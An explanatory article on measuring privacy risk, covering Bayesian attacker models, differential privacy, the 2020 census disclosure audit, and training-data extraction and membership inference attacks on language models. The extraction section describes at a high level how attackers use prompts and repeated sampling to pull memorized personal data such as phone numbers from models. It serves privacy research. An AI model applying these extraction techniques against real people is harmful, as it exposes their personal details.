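# Attacker knowledge and privacy risk: from census disclosure audits to training-data extraction from language models

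## Differential privacy, training-data extraction and the attacker's prior knowledge

Statistical agencies publish counts computed from personal records, and AI companies release language models trained on text that contains personal details. Someone may use either kind of release to learn about a particular person. Privacy researchers call anyone who does this an attacker, whatever the motive. How much an attacker learns depends on the release and on what the attacker already knew.

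A landlord who owns every home on a city block might know the race, ethnicity and age group of every resident except one tenant. The landlord could then work out something about that tenant by comparing the Census Bureau's published counts for the block with a tally of the other residents. In contrast, someone who asks a chatbot for a named person's phone number knows almost nothing about the rest of the training text, and without the chatbot would be guessing among millions of numbers.

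The landlord example comes from Kazan and Reiter's *Assessing Statistical Disclosure Risk for Differentially Private, Hierarchical Count Data* (2022). They calculated how much such an attacker's beliefs would change after seeing counts protected like those of the 2020 US census. Whether a similar calculation can measure what the chatbot user gains is an open question.

### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

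The probability that an attacker gives to a fact before seeing a release is the prior. The probability after seeing it is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two through the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed output is if the fact is true than if it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a fact are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose the landlord gives a probability of 0.2 to the tenant being Hispanic, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The published count is three times as probable if the tenant is Hispanic as if not, so the posterior odds are 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43. The posterior-to-prior ratio, which compares the probabilities rather than the odds, is about 2.1. A ratio of 1 would mean that the landlord had learned nothing.

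The attacker's knowledge can affect the likelihood ratio as well as the prior. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) give the example of an exact count of 52-year-old women, which is 523 if a woman named Jessie is in the data and 522 if she is not. An attacker who has already counted the other 522 learns Jessie's age from the published count, while an attacker who hasn't learns almost nothing about her. Kifer and colleagues expect economists, statisticians and demographers to disagree widely about which assumptions about the attacker are reasonable.

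### Differential privacy and its variants

Differential privacy (DP) avoids having to choose among those suggestions. It requires randomness in the computation, usually in the form of added noise, and limits how much one record can change the probabilities of the outputs. Call the randomized computation M, and let x and x′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

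Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Intuitively, differential privacy (DP) means that changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. In pure DP, δ is zero and the likelihood ratio between neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record, is at most e^ε. At ε = 0 the ratio is always 1, so the output carries no information about the data. A small positive δ allows the ratio to exceed e^ε for rare outputs.

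"Differ in one record" has two meanings. Under add/remove neighbours, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks, so the guarantee concerns whether a person is in the data. Under substitute neighbours, both datasets contain a record for the person, but its contents differ. The Census Bureau used substitute neighbours because it had already published the total US population, 331,449,281. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Membership* that most software for private machine learning uses add/remove neighbours. An add/remove guarantee of ε implies in general only a substitute guarantee of 2ε. An add/remove guarantee of ε = 4 therefore caps the likelihood ratio at e⁴, or about 55, for a person's presence, and at e⁸, or nearly 3,000, for the contents of that person's record. The second figure is the relevant one for an attack like the landlord's, because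 the landlord already knows that the tenant exists and wants the contents of the record.

The privacy unit is what the guarantee protects, such as one person, one record or one sequence of text. In a census each person has one record, so protecting a record protects the person. But in text, a phone number might appear on ten web pages. If the unit is one page, the stated guarantee covers each page separately, and the number gets much weaker protection. Under pure DP, ε for the ten pages together is ten times as large.

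The 2020 census used a variant, zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), with a single parameter ρ. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, defined it by the condition that, for all neighbours x and x′ and every order α greater than 1,

D_α(M(x) ‖ M(x′)) ≤ ρα

Here D_α is the Rényi divergence of order α, a measure of how different two probability distributions are:

D_α(P ‖ Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ P(y)^α Q(y)^(1−α)

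The sum runs over all outputs y, and a higher α gives more weight to outputs with large likelihood ratios. zCDP requires large likelihood ratios to be rare, and larger ones to be rarer. The definition suits Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. If one record can change a count by at most 1, adding Gaussian noise with variance σ² gives ρ = 1/(2σ²). When an agency publishes several noisy results, their ρ values add up.

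A zCDP guarantee converts into ordinary DP for any chosen δ above zero, with natural logarithms throughout:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ log(1/δ))

Kazan and Reiter give ρ = 2.56 for the census, which yields ε = 17.91 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The same ρ yields an ε of about 13.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so no single ε sums up the guarantee. An ε of 17.91 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 60 million, but that is an extreme. With Gaussian noise, if one difference between two datasets uses all of ρ, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio centres on ρ when the dataset in the numerator is the true one. This corresponds to a ratio of e^2.56, or about 13.

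Another variant, f-DP, describes the attacker's problem as a test. In *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Dong, Roth and Su (2019) consider an attacker who sees the output and must decide which of two neighbouring datasets produced it, for instance one with Alice's record or one without it. Deciding that her record was included when it was not is a false alarm, and the opposite error is a miss. M satisfies f-DP if, for any pair of neighbours, every test with a false-alarm rate of a has a miss rate of at least f(a). Blind guessing gives a miss rate of 1 − a. Pure DP with ε = 1 keeps the attacker close to blind guessing. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the attacker can detect Alice's record at most 2.7 percent of the time when it is present, compared with 1 percent by guessing.

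### How training text leaks from a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model produces a probability for every token that could come next. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write the probability of a continuation y₁, y₂, …, y_ℓ after a prompt p as a product:

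q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(y_ℓ | p, y₁, …, y_(ℓ−1))

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 therefore have a joint probability of 0.02. To generate text, a program repeatedly picks a token and appends it. It may always pick the most probable token, so that a given prompt always produces the same continuation, or it may draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. All of these probabilities depend on the prompt, so an attacker can influence them by putting what they already know into the prompt.

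A model has memorized a training text if it gives the text a higher probability than the text's general predictability explains. For example, if a phone number's area code is known but the model has no information about the other seven digits, the model gives each of those digits a probability of about 0.1 and the whole number about one in ten million. General predictability would not explain a probability of 0.3 for the correct number after the person's name. Memorization is harder to identify in ordinary prose, because a stock phrase at the end of a letter can be highly probable even if that letter was never in the training data.

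Extraction means getting the model to output memorized training text. A common test splits a training text in two, gives the model the first part as a prompt and checks whether the second part comes out. A model may have memorized a text that no prompt reliably brings out. The chance of extraction also grows with the number of attempts. If a continuation has probability p on each attempt, it appears at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which for p = 0.01 and n = 100 is about 63 percent. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, observe that an attacker can often verify a phone number or credit card number by outside means, so getting the right number on the fortieth attempt can be as useful as getting it on the first.

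Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a given record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studied it for attackers who can query a model but not inspect its workings. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes the strongest attacks, in which the attacker trains additional models, some with the record and some without it, then checks which group the target model's behaviour on that record resembles. Unlike the chatbot user, this attacker already has the complete text and is trying to learn only whether it was in the training data.

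Developers can give a language model a DP guarantee by training it with DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure. At each step, the program draws a random sample of training examples and computes a gradient for each one, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to fit that example better. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C to that length, which limits each example's influence on the update. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise scaled to C, divides by the sample size and adjusts the parameters. Tracking the privacy loss over all steps gives the final ε and δ. Further processing of a DP output cannot weaken the guarantee if it makes no new use of the training data, so the guarantee also covers everything the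 finished model generates. The same kind of theorem therefore applies to noisy census counts and to models trained with DP-SGD.

### A guarantee for every attacker

Older methods of protecting published tables relied on assumptions about what outsiders knew. In cell suppression, for example, an agency withholds some counts. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, explain that an attacker who knows one count the agency assumed was secret may be able to reconstruct many of the others. That count may also become public after the tables are published, when the agency can no longer withdraw them. DP's designers wanted protection that would hold even if attackers knew, or later learned, more than expected. Their definition compares the probabilities of outputs under neighbouring datasets, without reference to anyone's beliefs. Abadi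 and colleagues even allow for an attacker who has the model's parameters, knows the full training procedure and controls all the training data except one record.

Kifer and colleagues explain what this means for an attacker's beliefs by comparing the actual release with a counterfactual one. In the counterfactual, the agency first replaces Jessie's record with one drawn at random from what the attacker would expect of her, given everyone else's data. Under pure DP, the attacker's posterior about Jessie after the actual release is between e^−ε and e^ε times the posterior after the counterfactual release, for every prior and every output.

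The comparison is simplest for a strong attacker, one who knows every record except the target's and has a prior over the target's. This attacker learns nothing new from the counterfactual release, so the counterfactual posterior equals the prior and the limit applies directly to the posterior-to-prior ratio. The landlord is a strong attacker within a single block. Attackers who know less also learn general facts about the population from a release, and these can greatly change their beliefs about Jessie even if her record was never used.

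For zCDP the guarantee needs a qualification. Kifer and colleagues describe a dataset of 100 people, including Jessie, all of whom are Hispanic. The attacker is certain that the other 99 are not Hispanic and gives Jessie a 1 percent chance of being Hispanic. The agency adds Gaussian noise with variance 1 to the count of Hispanic people and publishes 101.3. The attacker thinks the true count must be 0 or 1, and the published figure is extremely improbable under either. But it is about e^101 times as probable under a count of 1 as under a count of 0, which outweighs the 1 percent prior and makes the attacker almost sure that Jessie is Hispanic. Kifer and colleagues' results for zCDP therefore limit how often large changes in belief occur when the attacker's prior is correct.

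Because differential privacy limits a ratio, the most a particular attacker can gain depends on the attacker's prior probability as well as on ε. Take pure DP with ε = 1, and suppose that the landlord and the chatbot user both know every record but the target's. The landlord's probability can rise from 0.2 to at most 0.40, and the chatbot user's from one in ten million to at most 2.7 in ten million. The chatbot user has the higher possible posterior-to-prior ratio, 2.7 against 2.0, but still knows almost nothing about the target's record, which is one reason statisticians disagree about how to measure disclosure risk. At ε = 17.91, the ceilings are near certainty for the landlord and about 86 percent for the chatbot user. Ceilings that high rule out very little, and the actual gain may be far below them. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) says that the protection actually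 achieved is hard to know for the similarly large ε that the Census Bureau announced.

DP limits how much an attacker can gain, but estimating the actual gain requires specifying the attacker. Abowd and colleagues explain that a statement about absolute risk requires assumptions about the attacker's information and strategy, and that DP offers relative guarantees to avoid those assumptions. Kazan and Reiter make such assumptions for the landlord, including an explicit prior. Researchers who test language models for extraction seldom write down a prior for the chatbot user. Instead, their choice of prompt determines what the attacker knows, which might be only a name or the full page of text that came before the phone number.

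## How the census audit computes an attacker's posterior

Statisticians explicitly modelled attackers' beliefs long before differential privacy existed. Kazan and Reiter trace the approach to Duncan and Lambert, who proposed in 1986 to measure disclosure risk by working out what a Bayesian attacker with a particular target would conclude from released data. McClure and Reiter applied the idea to differentially private data in their 2012 paper, *Differential privacy and statistical disclosure risk measures*. They generated artificial datasets that satisfied ε-DP, made assumptions about what an attacker knew, and computed the attacker's probability of uncovering the true values. They found the two ways of measuring privacy "not easily reconciled". The attacker's probability depends heavily on the particular values in the data, which differential privacy does not take into account.

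Several researchers wanted the Census Bureau to release its noisy counts without the adjustments that turned them into the published tables. The question of whether to do so led to the census audit. JASON, a group that advises the US government on science and technology, examined the Bureau's methods in *Consistency and Privacy for the 2020 Census* (2022). It recommended releasing the noisy counts behind published statistics where this would not cause "undue disclosure risk", and evaluating how much more accurately and confidently an attacker could infer a person's characteristics with the Bureau's data than without it. Kazan and Reiter posted a method for this evaluation in 2022, and the journal *Statistica Sinica* published it in 2025.

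### The noisy counts and the 2020 budget

The Bureau produced the 2020 redistricting data with the TopDown algorithm, which Abowd and colleagues describe in two phases. In the measurement phase, the algorithm counts people at six geographic levels, from the nation down to the census block, and adds random noise to the counts. The most detailed set of counts is a histogram with 2,016 cells, one for each combination of 63 race categories, Hispanic or non-Hispanic ethnicity, voting age or younger, and eight types of living quarters, such as a household or a nursing home. Most of these cells are empty in any one block, but the algorithm adds noise to them too, so many of the noisy counts are negative.

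The estimation phase starts with the national counts and works down. At each level, the program looks for non-negative whole numbers that closely fit the noisy counts and add up to the figures for the level above. It needs such numbers because the Bureau's tabulation system works from a list of individual records, which cannot contain a negative or fractional number of people.

Everyone who lives in a block also lives in a tract, a county and a state, so the privacy losses at the six levels add up. The Bureau divided its total ρ of 2.56 for counts of people as follows. Kazan and Reiter use the share for the detailed histogram, shown in the last column.

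| Geographic level | Share of the total | ρ for all counts at this level | ρ for the detailed histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% | 0.065 | 0.051 |
| State | 35.1% | 0.899 | 0.051 |
| County | 10.9% | 0.279 | 0.051 |
| Tract | 16.8% | 0.429 | 0.050 |
| Block group | 30.6% | 0.784 | 0.247 |
| Block | 4.0% | 0.103 | 0.099 |

Counts for larger areas used most of the privacy budget behind the reported ε of 17.91. The block histogram's ρ of about 0.099 converts to an ε of about 3.1 at the same δ.

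Kazan and Reiter calculate what an attacker learns from the noisy counts before the estimation phase adjusts them. Their results should be an upper limit on the risk from the adjusted counts, if the adjustment makes no further use of the confidential data. In their supplement, they test a simplified adjustment that forces the block counts to add up to the block-group count, and find that it lowers the average risk only slightly.

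The real adjustment, however, uses the confidential data again. The Bureau published some totals exactly: each state's population, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and dormitories. Abowd and colleagues leave these totals out of their privacy accounting because standard DP theory provides no way to quantify the loss. Kazan and Reiter also leave them out and consider it unclear how the totals would change the attacker's conclusions.

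### From a released count to a posterior

The attacker in the audit is the landlord, who has complete knowledge of everyone on the target's block except the target, but not of people outside the block. Kazan and Reiter think it unlikely that anyone would have such knowledge about the whole United States. They still regard the landlord as a kind of worst case, because nobody could know more about the block without knowing something about the target.

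Suppose the landlord wants to know whether the tenant has a particular combination of characteristics, and already knows that m of the other residents have it. The block's true count for that combination is m + 1 if the tenant has it and m if not, so the audit only has to consider these two counts. The landlord's prior p is the probability that the count is m + 1.

The released count, x*, is the true count plus noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution, a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. If the true count is x, the probability of releasing x* is

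Pr(x* | x) = exp(−ρ(x* − x)²) / Σ exp(−ρk²)

where the sum runs over all whole numbers k. The variance of this noise is about 1/(2ρ). At ρ = 0.099 that is about 5, so the released count typically misses the true one by two or three people, while the landlord is trying to detect a difference of one.

Bayes' rule then gives the landlord's posterior, which is formula (3.1) in the audit:

posterior = p·exp(−ρ(x* − m − 1)²) / [p·exp(−ρ(x* − m − 1)²) + (1 − p)·exp(−ρ(x* − m)²)]

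The sum from the noise formula has cancelled, because it is the same for both possible counts. The formula becomes simpler still in terms of odds. Dividing the probability of x* under a count of m + 1 by its probability under a count of m gives a likelihood ratio of exp(ρ(x* − m)² − ρ(x* − m − 1)²). The squares cancel when expanded, and if nobody else in the block has the combination, so that m = 0, the result is

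likelihood ratio = exp(ρ(2x* − 1))

A released count of 1 or more therefore raises the landlord's probability, and a count of 0 or less lowers it. At ρ = 0.099, each increase of 1 in the released count multiplies the odds by about 1.22. The ratio has no upper limit, but very high ratios require very large noise, which is rare.

If m is not 0, x* − m replaces x* in the formula and nothing else changes, so a tenant who shares the combination with ten neighbours faces the same risk as one who is unique in the block. The landlord's knowledge of the neighbours enters the formula through m, and beliefs about the tenant enter only through p. Kazan and Reiter point out that the same formula, with only the meaning of p changed, covers other questions, such as whether the tenant returned a census form or gave a false answer.

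### A district with one unique resident

The Census Bureau can release individual census records after 72 years, so Kazan and Reiter could test the method on real people from the 1940 census. They chose an enumeration district in Dare County, North Carolina, about the size of a modern block. It had 45 residents, all non-Hispanic and living in households: 34 white people of voting age, ten younger white people and one Black person of voting age. The attacker knows about the 44 white residents and wants to know whether the remaining resident is a Black, non-Hispanic person of voting age living in a household. The true count for that combination is 1, and the known count m is 0.

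The 2020 block-level ρ of 0.099 gives the following results for several possible releases.

| Released count | Likelihood ratio | Chance of this release if the true count is 1 | Posterior from a prior of 1/2 | Posterior from a prior of 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.50 | 3.6% | 0.333 | 0.053 |
| 0 | 0.91 | 16.1% | 0.475 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 17.8% | 0.525 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 16.1% | 0.574 | 0.130 |
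| 4 | 2.00 | 7.3% | 0.667 | 0.182 |
| 5 | 2.44 | 3.6% | 0.710 | 0.213 |

For a released count of 4, the likelihood ratio is exp(0.099 × 7), or 2.00. An attacker with a prior of 1/2 goes from even odds to odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 0.667. An attacker with a prior of 1/10 goes from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or 0.182.

When the true count is 1, Kazan and Reiter's noise formula gives a 7.3 percent chance of a release of 4, a 3.6 percent chance of a release of 5, and about a 13 percent chance of a release of 4 or more. Their printed table lists only 3.6 percent for a release of 4 and 1.5 percent for a release of 5, which are the chances when the true count is 0. Large shifts towards the truth are therefore about twice as common as the table suggests. Even with the lower figures, Kazan and Reiter expected shifts of this size in a sizable number of the country's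 millions of blocks, and they left it to policymakers to decide whether that was acceptable.

The agency has to choose ρ before it knows what the noise will be, so it needs a figure that does not depend on one release. Kazan and Reiter average the posterior over all possible releases, weighting each by its probability given the true count:

average posterior = Σ Pr(x* | true count) × posterior after x*

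Dividing this average by p gives an average posterior-to-prior ratio. A second measure is based on an attacker who must answer yes or no and picks the more probable answer. The table shows both measures for five priors. The smallest prior spreads the attacker's belief evenly over the 864 combinations possible in 1940.

| Prior | Average posterior | Average posterior-to-prior ratio | Chance that the guess is right |
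|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.524 | 1.05 | 59% |
| 1/5 | 0.225 | 1.13 | 0.2% |
| 1/10 | 0.117 | 1.17 | under 0.001% |
| 1/50 | 0.024 | 1.21 | under 0.001% |
| 1/864 | 0.0014 | 1.22 | under 0.001% |

The prior has only a mild effect on the average ratio, which levels off at exp(2ρ), or about 1.22, for very small priors. It has a much larger effect on the yes-or-no guess. With a prior of 1/2, "yes" is the better answer whenever the released count is 1 or more. With a prior of 1/5, "yes" is better only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 4, which requires a released count of at least 8. When the true count is 1, that happens about once in 560 releases, so the attacker almost always answers "no", just as they would without the census.

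The guess also responds erratically to ρ, because it changes only when the posterior crosses one half. At a prior of 1/5, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the counts more accurate but lowers the chance of a correct "yes" from about 30 percent to 28 percent. In both cases the attacker guesses "yes" only if the released count is 2 or more, which is less likely when there is less noise.

All of these figures assume that the target has the combination. If the true count were 0, the average posterior from a prior of 1/2 would fall to 0.476. Kazan and Reiter give a 3.6 percent chance of a release of 4 in that case, which would double the attacker's odds that the target has the combination, even though the target does not. The audit measures how far a release moves an attacker towards the truth, so it does not count the harm to people about whom the attacker reaches a wrong conclusion.

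Kazan and Reiter conclude that the Bureau's ρ for the block histogram was reasonable. In their plots, the attacker gains little when ρ is below about 0.25, gains rapidly between 0.25 and 5, and is nearly certain above 5. The lower threshold is more accurate for an attacker with a prior of 1/2 than for one with a small prior. At ρ = 0.25, the average ratio is about 1.1 for a prior of 1/2 but about 1.6 for a prior of 1/864.

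A total budget can be a misleading measure of privacy risk. In April 2021 the Bureau published trial data with a total ρ of 1.05 for counts of people, less than half the final 2.56. But Abowd and colleagues report that about half of the trial budget went to the block level, which gave the detailed block histogram a ρ of about 0.51. By the same formulas, an attacker with a prior of 1/2 would have guessed right about 70 percent of the time under the trial settings, compared with 59 percent under the final ones. For a prior of 1/864, the average ratio would have been about 2.8 instead of 1.22. The final release protected the tenant better from the landlord despite its much larger total budget, because the Bureau had moved most of the block-level budget to block groups and tracts.

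### The neighbour relation behind ρ

The audit and the Bureau use different noise variances for the same ρ. Kazan and Reiter use a variance of 1/(2ρ), which is correct for add/remove neighbours, where one record can change only one cell of the histogram, by 1. The Bureau defines ρ for substitute neighbours, where changing a person's record takes 1 from one cell and adds 1 to another, so the same ρ requires twice the variance. In an appendix, Abowd and colleagues set the variance at 1/ρ, which is about 10 for the block histogram, compared with about 5 in the audit.

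Whether this changes the results depends on which alternatives the attacker considers. Suppose the landlord knows everything about the tenant except whether the tenant is Hispanic. The tenant belongs in one of two cells, and the landlord can use the noisy counts of both. If a and b are those counts after subtracting the residents the landlord already knows, the likelihood ratio is exp(ρ(a − b)). Two counts with a variance of 10 give the landlord as much information, on average, as one count with a variance of 5, so the audit's figures stay almost exactly the same.

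A landlord who looks at only one of the cells learns less. With a prior of 1/2, the guess is right about 56 percent of the time instead of 59, and for very small priors the average ratio is about 1.10 instead of 1.22. The lower ratio also applies to an attacker who considers all 864 combinations equally likely, even if that attacker reads every cell. The audit overstates this attacker's average gain because the evidence against the other combinations is spread over 863 cells, each of which helps only a little.

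### Counts for larger areas

The landlord can also use published counts for the area around the block. If the landlord already knows five people in the block with some combination of characteristics, and the count for the block group is five, the tenant is probably not a sixth. To test how much this helps, Kazan and Reiter used another district from the 1940 census, in Granville County, North Carolina. One of its 209 residents was a white Hispanic person below voting age who lived in an institution for elderly, disabled and poor people. Nobody else among the county's 29,364 residents had that combination. Kazan and Reiter treated the district as the block and the county as the block group, and used the 2020 values of ρ for blocks and block groups.

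The attacker can get a second estimate of the target district's count by subtracting the noisy counts for the other 27 districts from the noisy county count. But each of those 27 counts has its own noise, and their sum has a variance of about 136, or a typical error of nearly 12 people. The estimate is therefore far too imprecise to distinguish a count of 1 from a count of 0.

The attacker in this test combines all the evidence with a Gibbs sampler, which alternately draws a plausible district count given the county count and a plausible county count given the district count. The share of draws in which the district count is 1 approximates the posterior. In one simulated release, the noisy counts were 2 for the target district, 1 for the county and −1 for the other districts together. An attacker with a prior of 1/2 would reach a posterior of 57.4 percent from the district count alone and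 57.0 percent from all three counts.

Across all releases, the county information turned a wrong guess into a right one 2.48 percent of the time and a right guess into a wrong one 1.83 percent of the time. The net gain was 0.65 percentage points on a success rate of 58.9 percent. Even a nearly exact county count, with ρ = 100, would raise the rate only to about 59.2 percent, because the attacker still wouldn't know which district those people lived in. Kazan and Reiter infer that the Bureau could have published more accurate figures for larger areas with little added risk from this attacker.

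That conclusion depends on the attacker knowing nothing about the other districts. In their supplement, Kazan and Reiter consider an attacker who knows the target's race, age group and living quarters but not their ethnicity, and who also knows that nobody else in the block group, or even in the county or state, shares those known characteristics. The count for the right combination is then 0 or 1 at each of those levels, and every released count bears directly on the target. The likelihood ratios multiply:

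likelihood ratio = exp(Σ ρᵢ(2xᵢ* − 1))

where the sum runs over the levels at which the attacker knows that the target is unique. With the 2020 values of ρ, an attacker with a prior of 1/2 who knows this only for the block guesses right 59 percent of the time. Knowing it for the block group as well raises the figure to about 66 percent, and knowing it for all six levels raises it to about 70 percent. For an attacker with a very small prior, the average posterior-to-prior ratio rises from 1.22 to about 2.0 and then to about 3.0. The block group makes the largest difference because its histogram received the largest ρ.

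The noise is the same as in the Granville test, but the attacker no longer has to subtract 27 noisy counts. Kazan and Reiter leave policymakers to judge whether such an attacker is realistic. An attacker seems unlikely to know that someone is unique in a state, though a neighbour might guess it correctly if the person's combination of characteristics is rare enough.

An attacker may also be wrong about the wider area. Kazan and Reiter return to the Granville set-up and suppose the attacker is certain that the county has 25 people with the target's characteristics, when it has only one. This error makes the attacker answer "yes" too often. If the target has the characteristics, the guess is right 74 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for an attacker without the false belief. If the target doesn't have them, the guess is right only 42 percent of the time. The average over these two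 equally likely cases is 58 percent, so the false belief doesn't help the attacker. But anyone who computed the risk only for the target's true value, as the main audit does, would conclude that the false belief had made the attacker more dangerous.

The version *Statistica Sinica* accepted has the same tables as the preprint but adds a warning about such priors to the main discussion. Kazan and Reiter recommend a prior that gives equal weight to every possible count for the wider area, so that the released data determine the result. They found that capping those counts at a sensible limit hardly changed the result.

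### Repeated releases

The redistricting data were the first of several sets of tables from the 2020 census. If the Bureau released a second noisy count of the same people, the attacker could use the posterior from the first release as the prior for the second. Kazan and Reiter show that the posterior-to-prior ratios of successive releases multiply. For example, if an attacker with a prior of 0.100 saw a count of 4 twice, with independent noise at ρ = 0.099, the posterior would be 0.182 after the first count and 0.308 after the second. The two ratios are 1.82 and 1.69, and their product is 3.08.

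This works when the attacker asks the same question of each release. An attacker could instead use one table to work out a neighbour's age and then subtract that neighbour from the counts in another table, which would change m as well as p. In attacks of this kind, one release supplies the background knowledge for a different attack on the next. Kazan and Reiter leave them to future research.

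## Which comparison of prior and posterior counts as disclosure risk

The census audit measures risk mainly by comparing an attacker's posterior with the prior. Some economists want agencies to assess the posterior itself. The theory behind differential privacy compares the posterior with the one the attacker would have reached if the agency had left out or replaced the target's record. A release can help an attacker by one of these measures but not by another.

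### One release and three attackers

Suppose a health agency surveys 1,000 smokers and counts those who have a certain lung disease. It adds as much noise to the count as the census audit assumed for a block (ρ = 0.099, a variance of about 5) and publishes the result, 184.

An insurer wants to know whether a smoker who did not take part has the disease. Before the release, the insurer thought the disease rate among smokers was equally likely to be 2 or 18 percent, so it put this smoker's chance of having the disease at 10 percent. A count of 184 nearly rules out the lower rate, so the insurer's estimate rises to 18 percent.

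One participant's neighbour has noticed oxygen deliveries and is 95 percent sure the participant has the disease. The count barely changes that belief.

A clinic worker has seen the records of 999 participants, 180 of whom have the disease. The remaining participant is young, so the clinic worker gives them a 10 percent chance of having it. The published count is 184, which is twice as probable if this participant has the disease as if they don't, so the clinic worker's estimate rises to 18 percent.

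| Attacker | Prior | Posterior | Posterior-to-prior ratio | Posterior divided by the posterior without the person's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Neighbour | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clinic worker | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Absolute risk is the posterior, and by that measure the neighbour is the greatest threat, despite having learned almost nothing from the agency. Relative risk is usually the ratio of posterior to prior, which is the same for the insurer and the clinic worker. The counterfactual comparison in the last column differs between the two. The insurer's target was never in the survey, so the insurer's gain cannot have come from that person's record.

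Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) explain the three measures with a medical analogy in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*. Absolute risk is like a patient's chance of dying within a given number of months. The posterior-to-prior ratio is like comparing that chance before and after a treatment, and the counterfactual comparison is like a trial with a placebo group.

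Kifer and colleagues describe a real case like the insurer's, in which a large study followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972 and established that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who knows the result will assign a higher cancer risk to a smoker born after 1972, even though the study cannot have used that person's data. Kifer and colleagues count an unwanted inference as a privacy breach only if the person's own record caused it. Jarmin and colleagues agree, though they accept that smokers may have paid more for insurance because of the study. They treat whether to publish harmful general facts as a separate policy decision.

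General facts are harder to distinguish from private ones in small groups. Jarmin and colleagues imagine a dataset revealing that all ten 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in one zip code have cancer, and they call this a breach. An attacker who initially thought every possible cancer rate in the group equally likely would become certain about each man after seeing the data. But if the agency had left one man out, the attacker would still have inferred from the other nine that he had cancer with probability 10/11, or 91 percent, so the counterfactual ratio is only 1.1. Publishing the exact count would still violate differential privacy, because its limit must also hold for an attacker who already knows about nine of the men.

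### Why no useful release can prevent every gain

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that someone could not learn without it. In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) proved that no useful database can meet this goal for every possible piece of side knowledge. In their example, the broadcaster Terry Gross's exact height is private, and an attacker knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If someone publishes average heights by nationality, the attacker can calculate hers. They also point out that a variant of the result applies even to people who are not in the database.

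The general proof constructs the side knowledge by a form of encryption. Suppose that a person's secret is the number 7305, and that a table due for publication contains the digits 1862, which no outsider could predict. Someone with access to the data adds the two numbers digit by digit, dropping any carries, and gives the attacker the result, 8167. That number is useless by itself, because every four-digit secret is equally compatible with it. Once the table is published, the attacker subtracts 1862 in the same way and recovers 7305.

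Dwork and Naor use a mathematical tool called an extractor to get nearly random bits from real statistics, which are not perfectly random. For noisy releases, they use a second kind of extractor that tolerates errors. The construction works only if the release contains enough information that people could not have predicted, which is also what makes a release useful.

Dwork and Naor call this attacker "arguably contrived", since somebody has to prepare the hint. Their theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all side knowledge. Agencies can still calculate what a particular attacker would gain, as Kazan and Reiter do for the landlord, or limit what each person's own record adds to what an attacker learns, as differential privacy does.

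### The dispute between Hotz and Jarmin

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy after simulating an attack on its 2010 tables. It found that an attacker with commercial databases could correctly reidentify between 52 million and 179 million of the 309 million people counted. *Balancing data privacy and usability in the federal statistical system* (Hotz, Bollinger and colleagues, 2022) gives these figures but argues that differential privacy limits the wrong quantity. It recommends that agencies assess absolute risk, which it defines as the probability that an attacker can both link a person to a released record and learn a confidential value.

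Hotz and colleagues argue mainly that people care about the absolute probability that something bad will happen to them. Someone with a tiny chance of dying from a disease may not mind if that chance doubles, while someone with a high chance will mind even a small relative increase. The researchers also want agencies to weigh the benefits of data against the harm from disclosure, and say that expected harm depends on the absolute probability. They cite simulations by McClure and Reiter in which absolute risk stayed high although relative risk was low. They also cite a study of datasets that all satisfied differential privacy with ε = 1. Depending on where the noise was added, an attacker could correctly match between 0.03 and 12 percent of the records.

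Hotz and colleagues treat the differential privacy limit as a limit on the posterior-to-prior ratio. That is correct for the clinic worker, who knows every other record, but not for the insurer. With ε = 0.1, the clinic worker's ratio could not exceed about 1.1. The insurer's would still be 1.8, because the noise would be far too small to hide the difference between 20 cases and 180.

Jarmin and colleagues, most of them at the Census Bureau, replied by setting out 13 criteria for a measure of disclosure risk. For example, a measure should assign low risk to a release from which nobody learns anything, and it should not count general knowledge as a breach. It should also allow for several kinds of attacker and let an agency add up the risk from separate releases.

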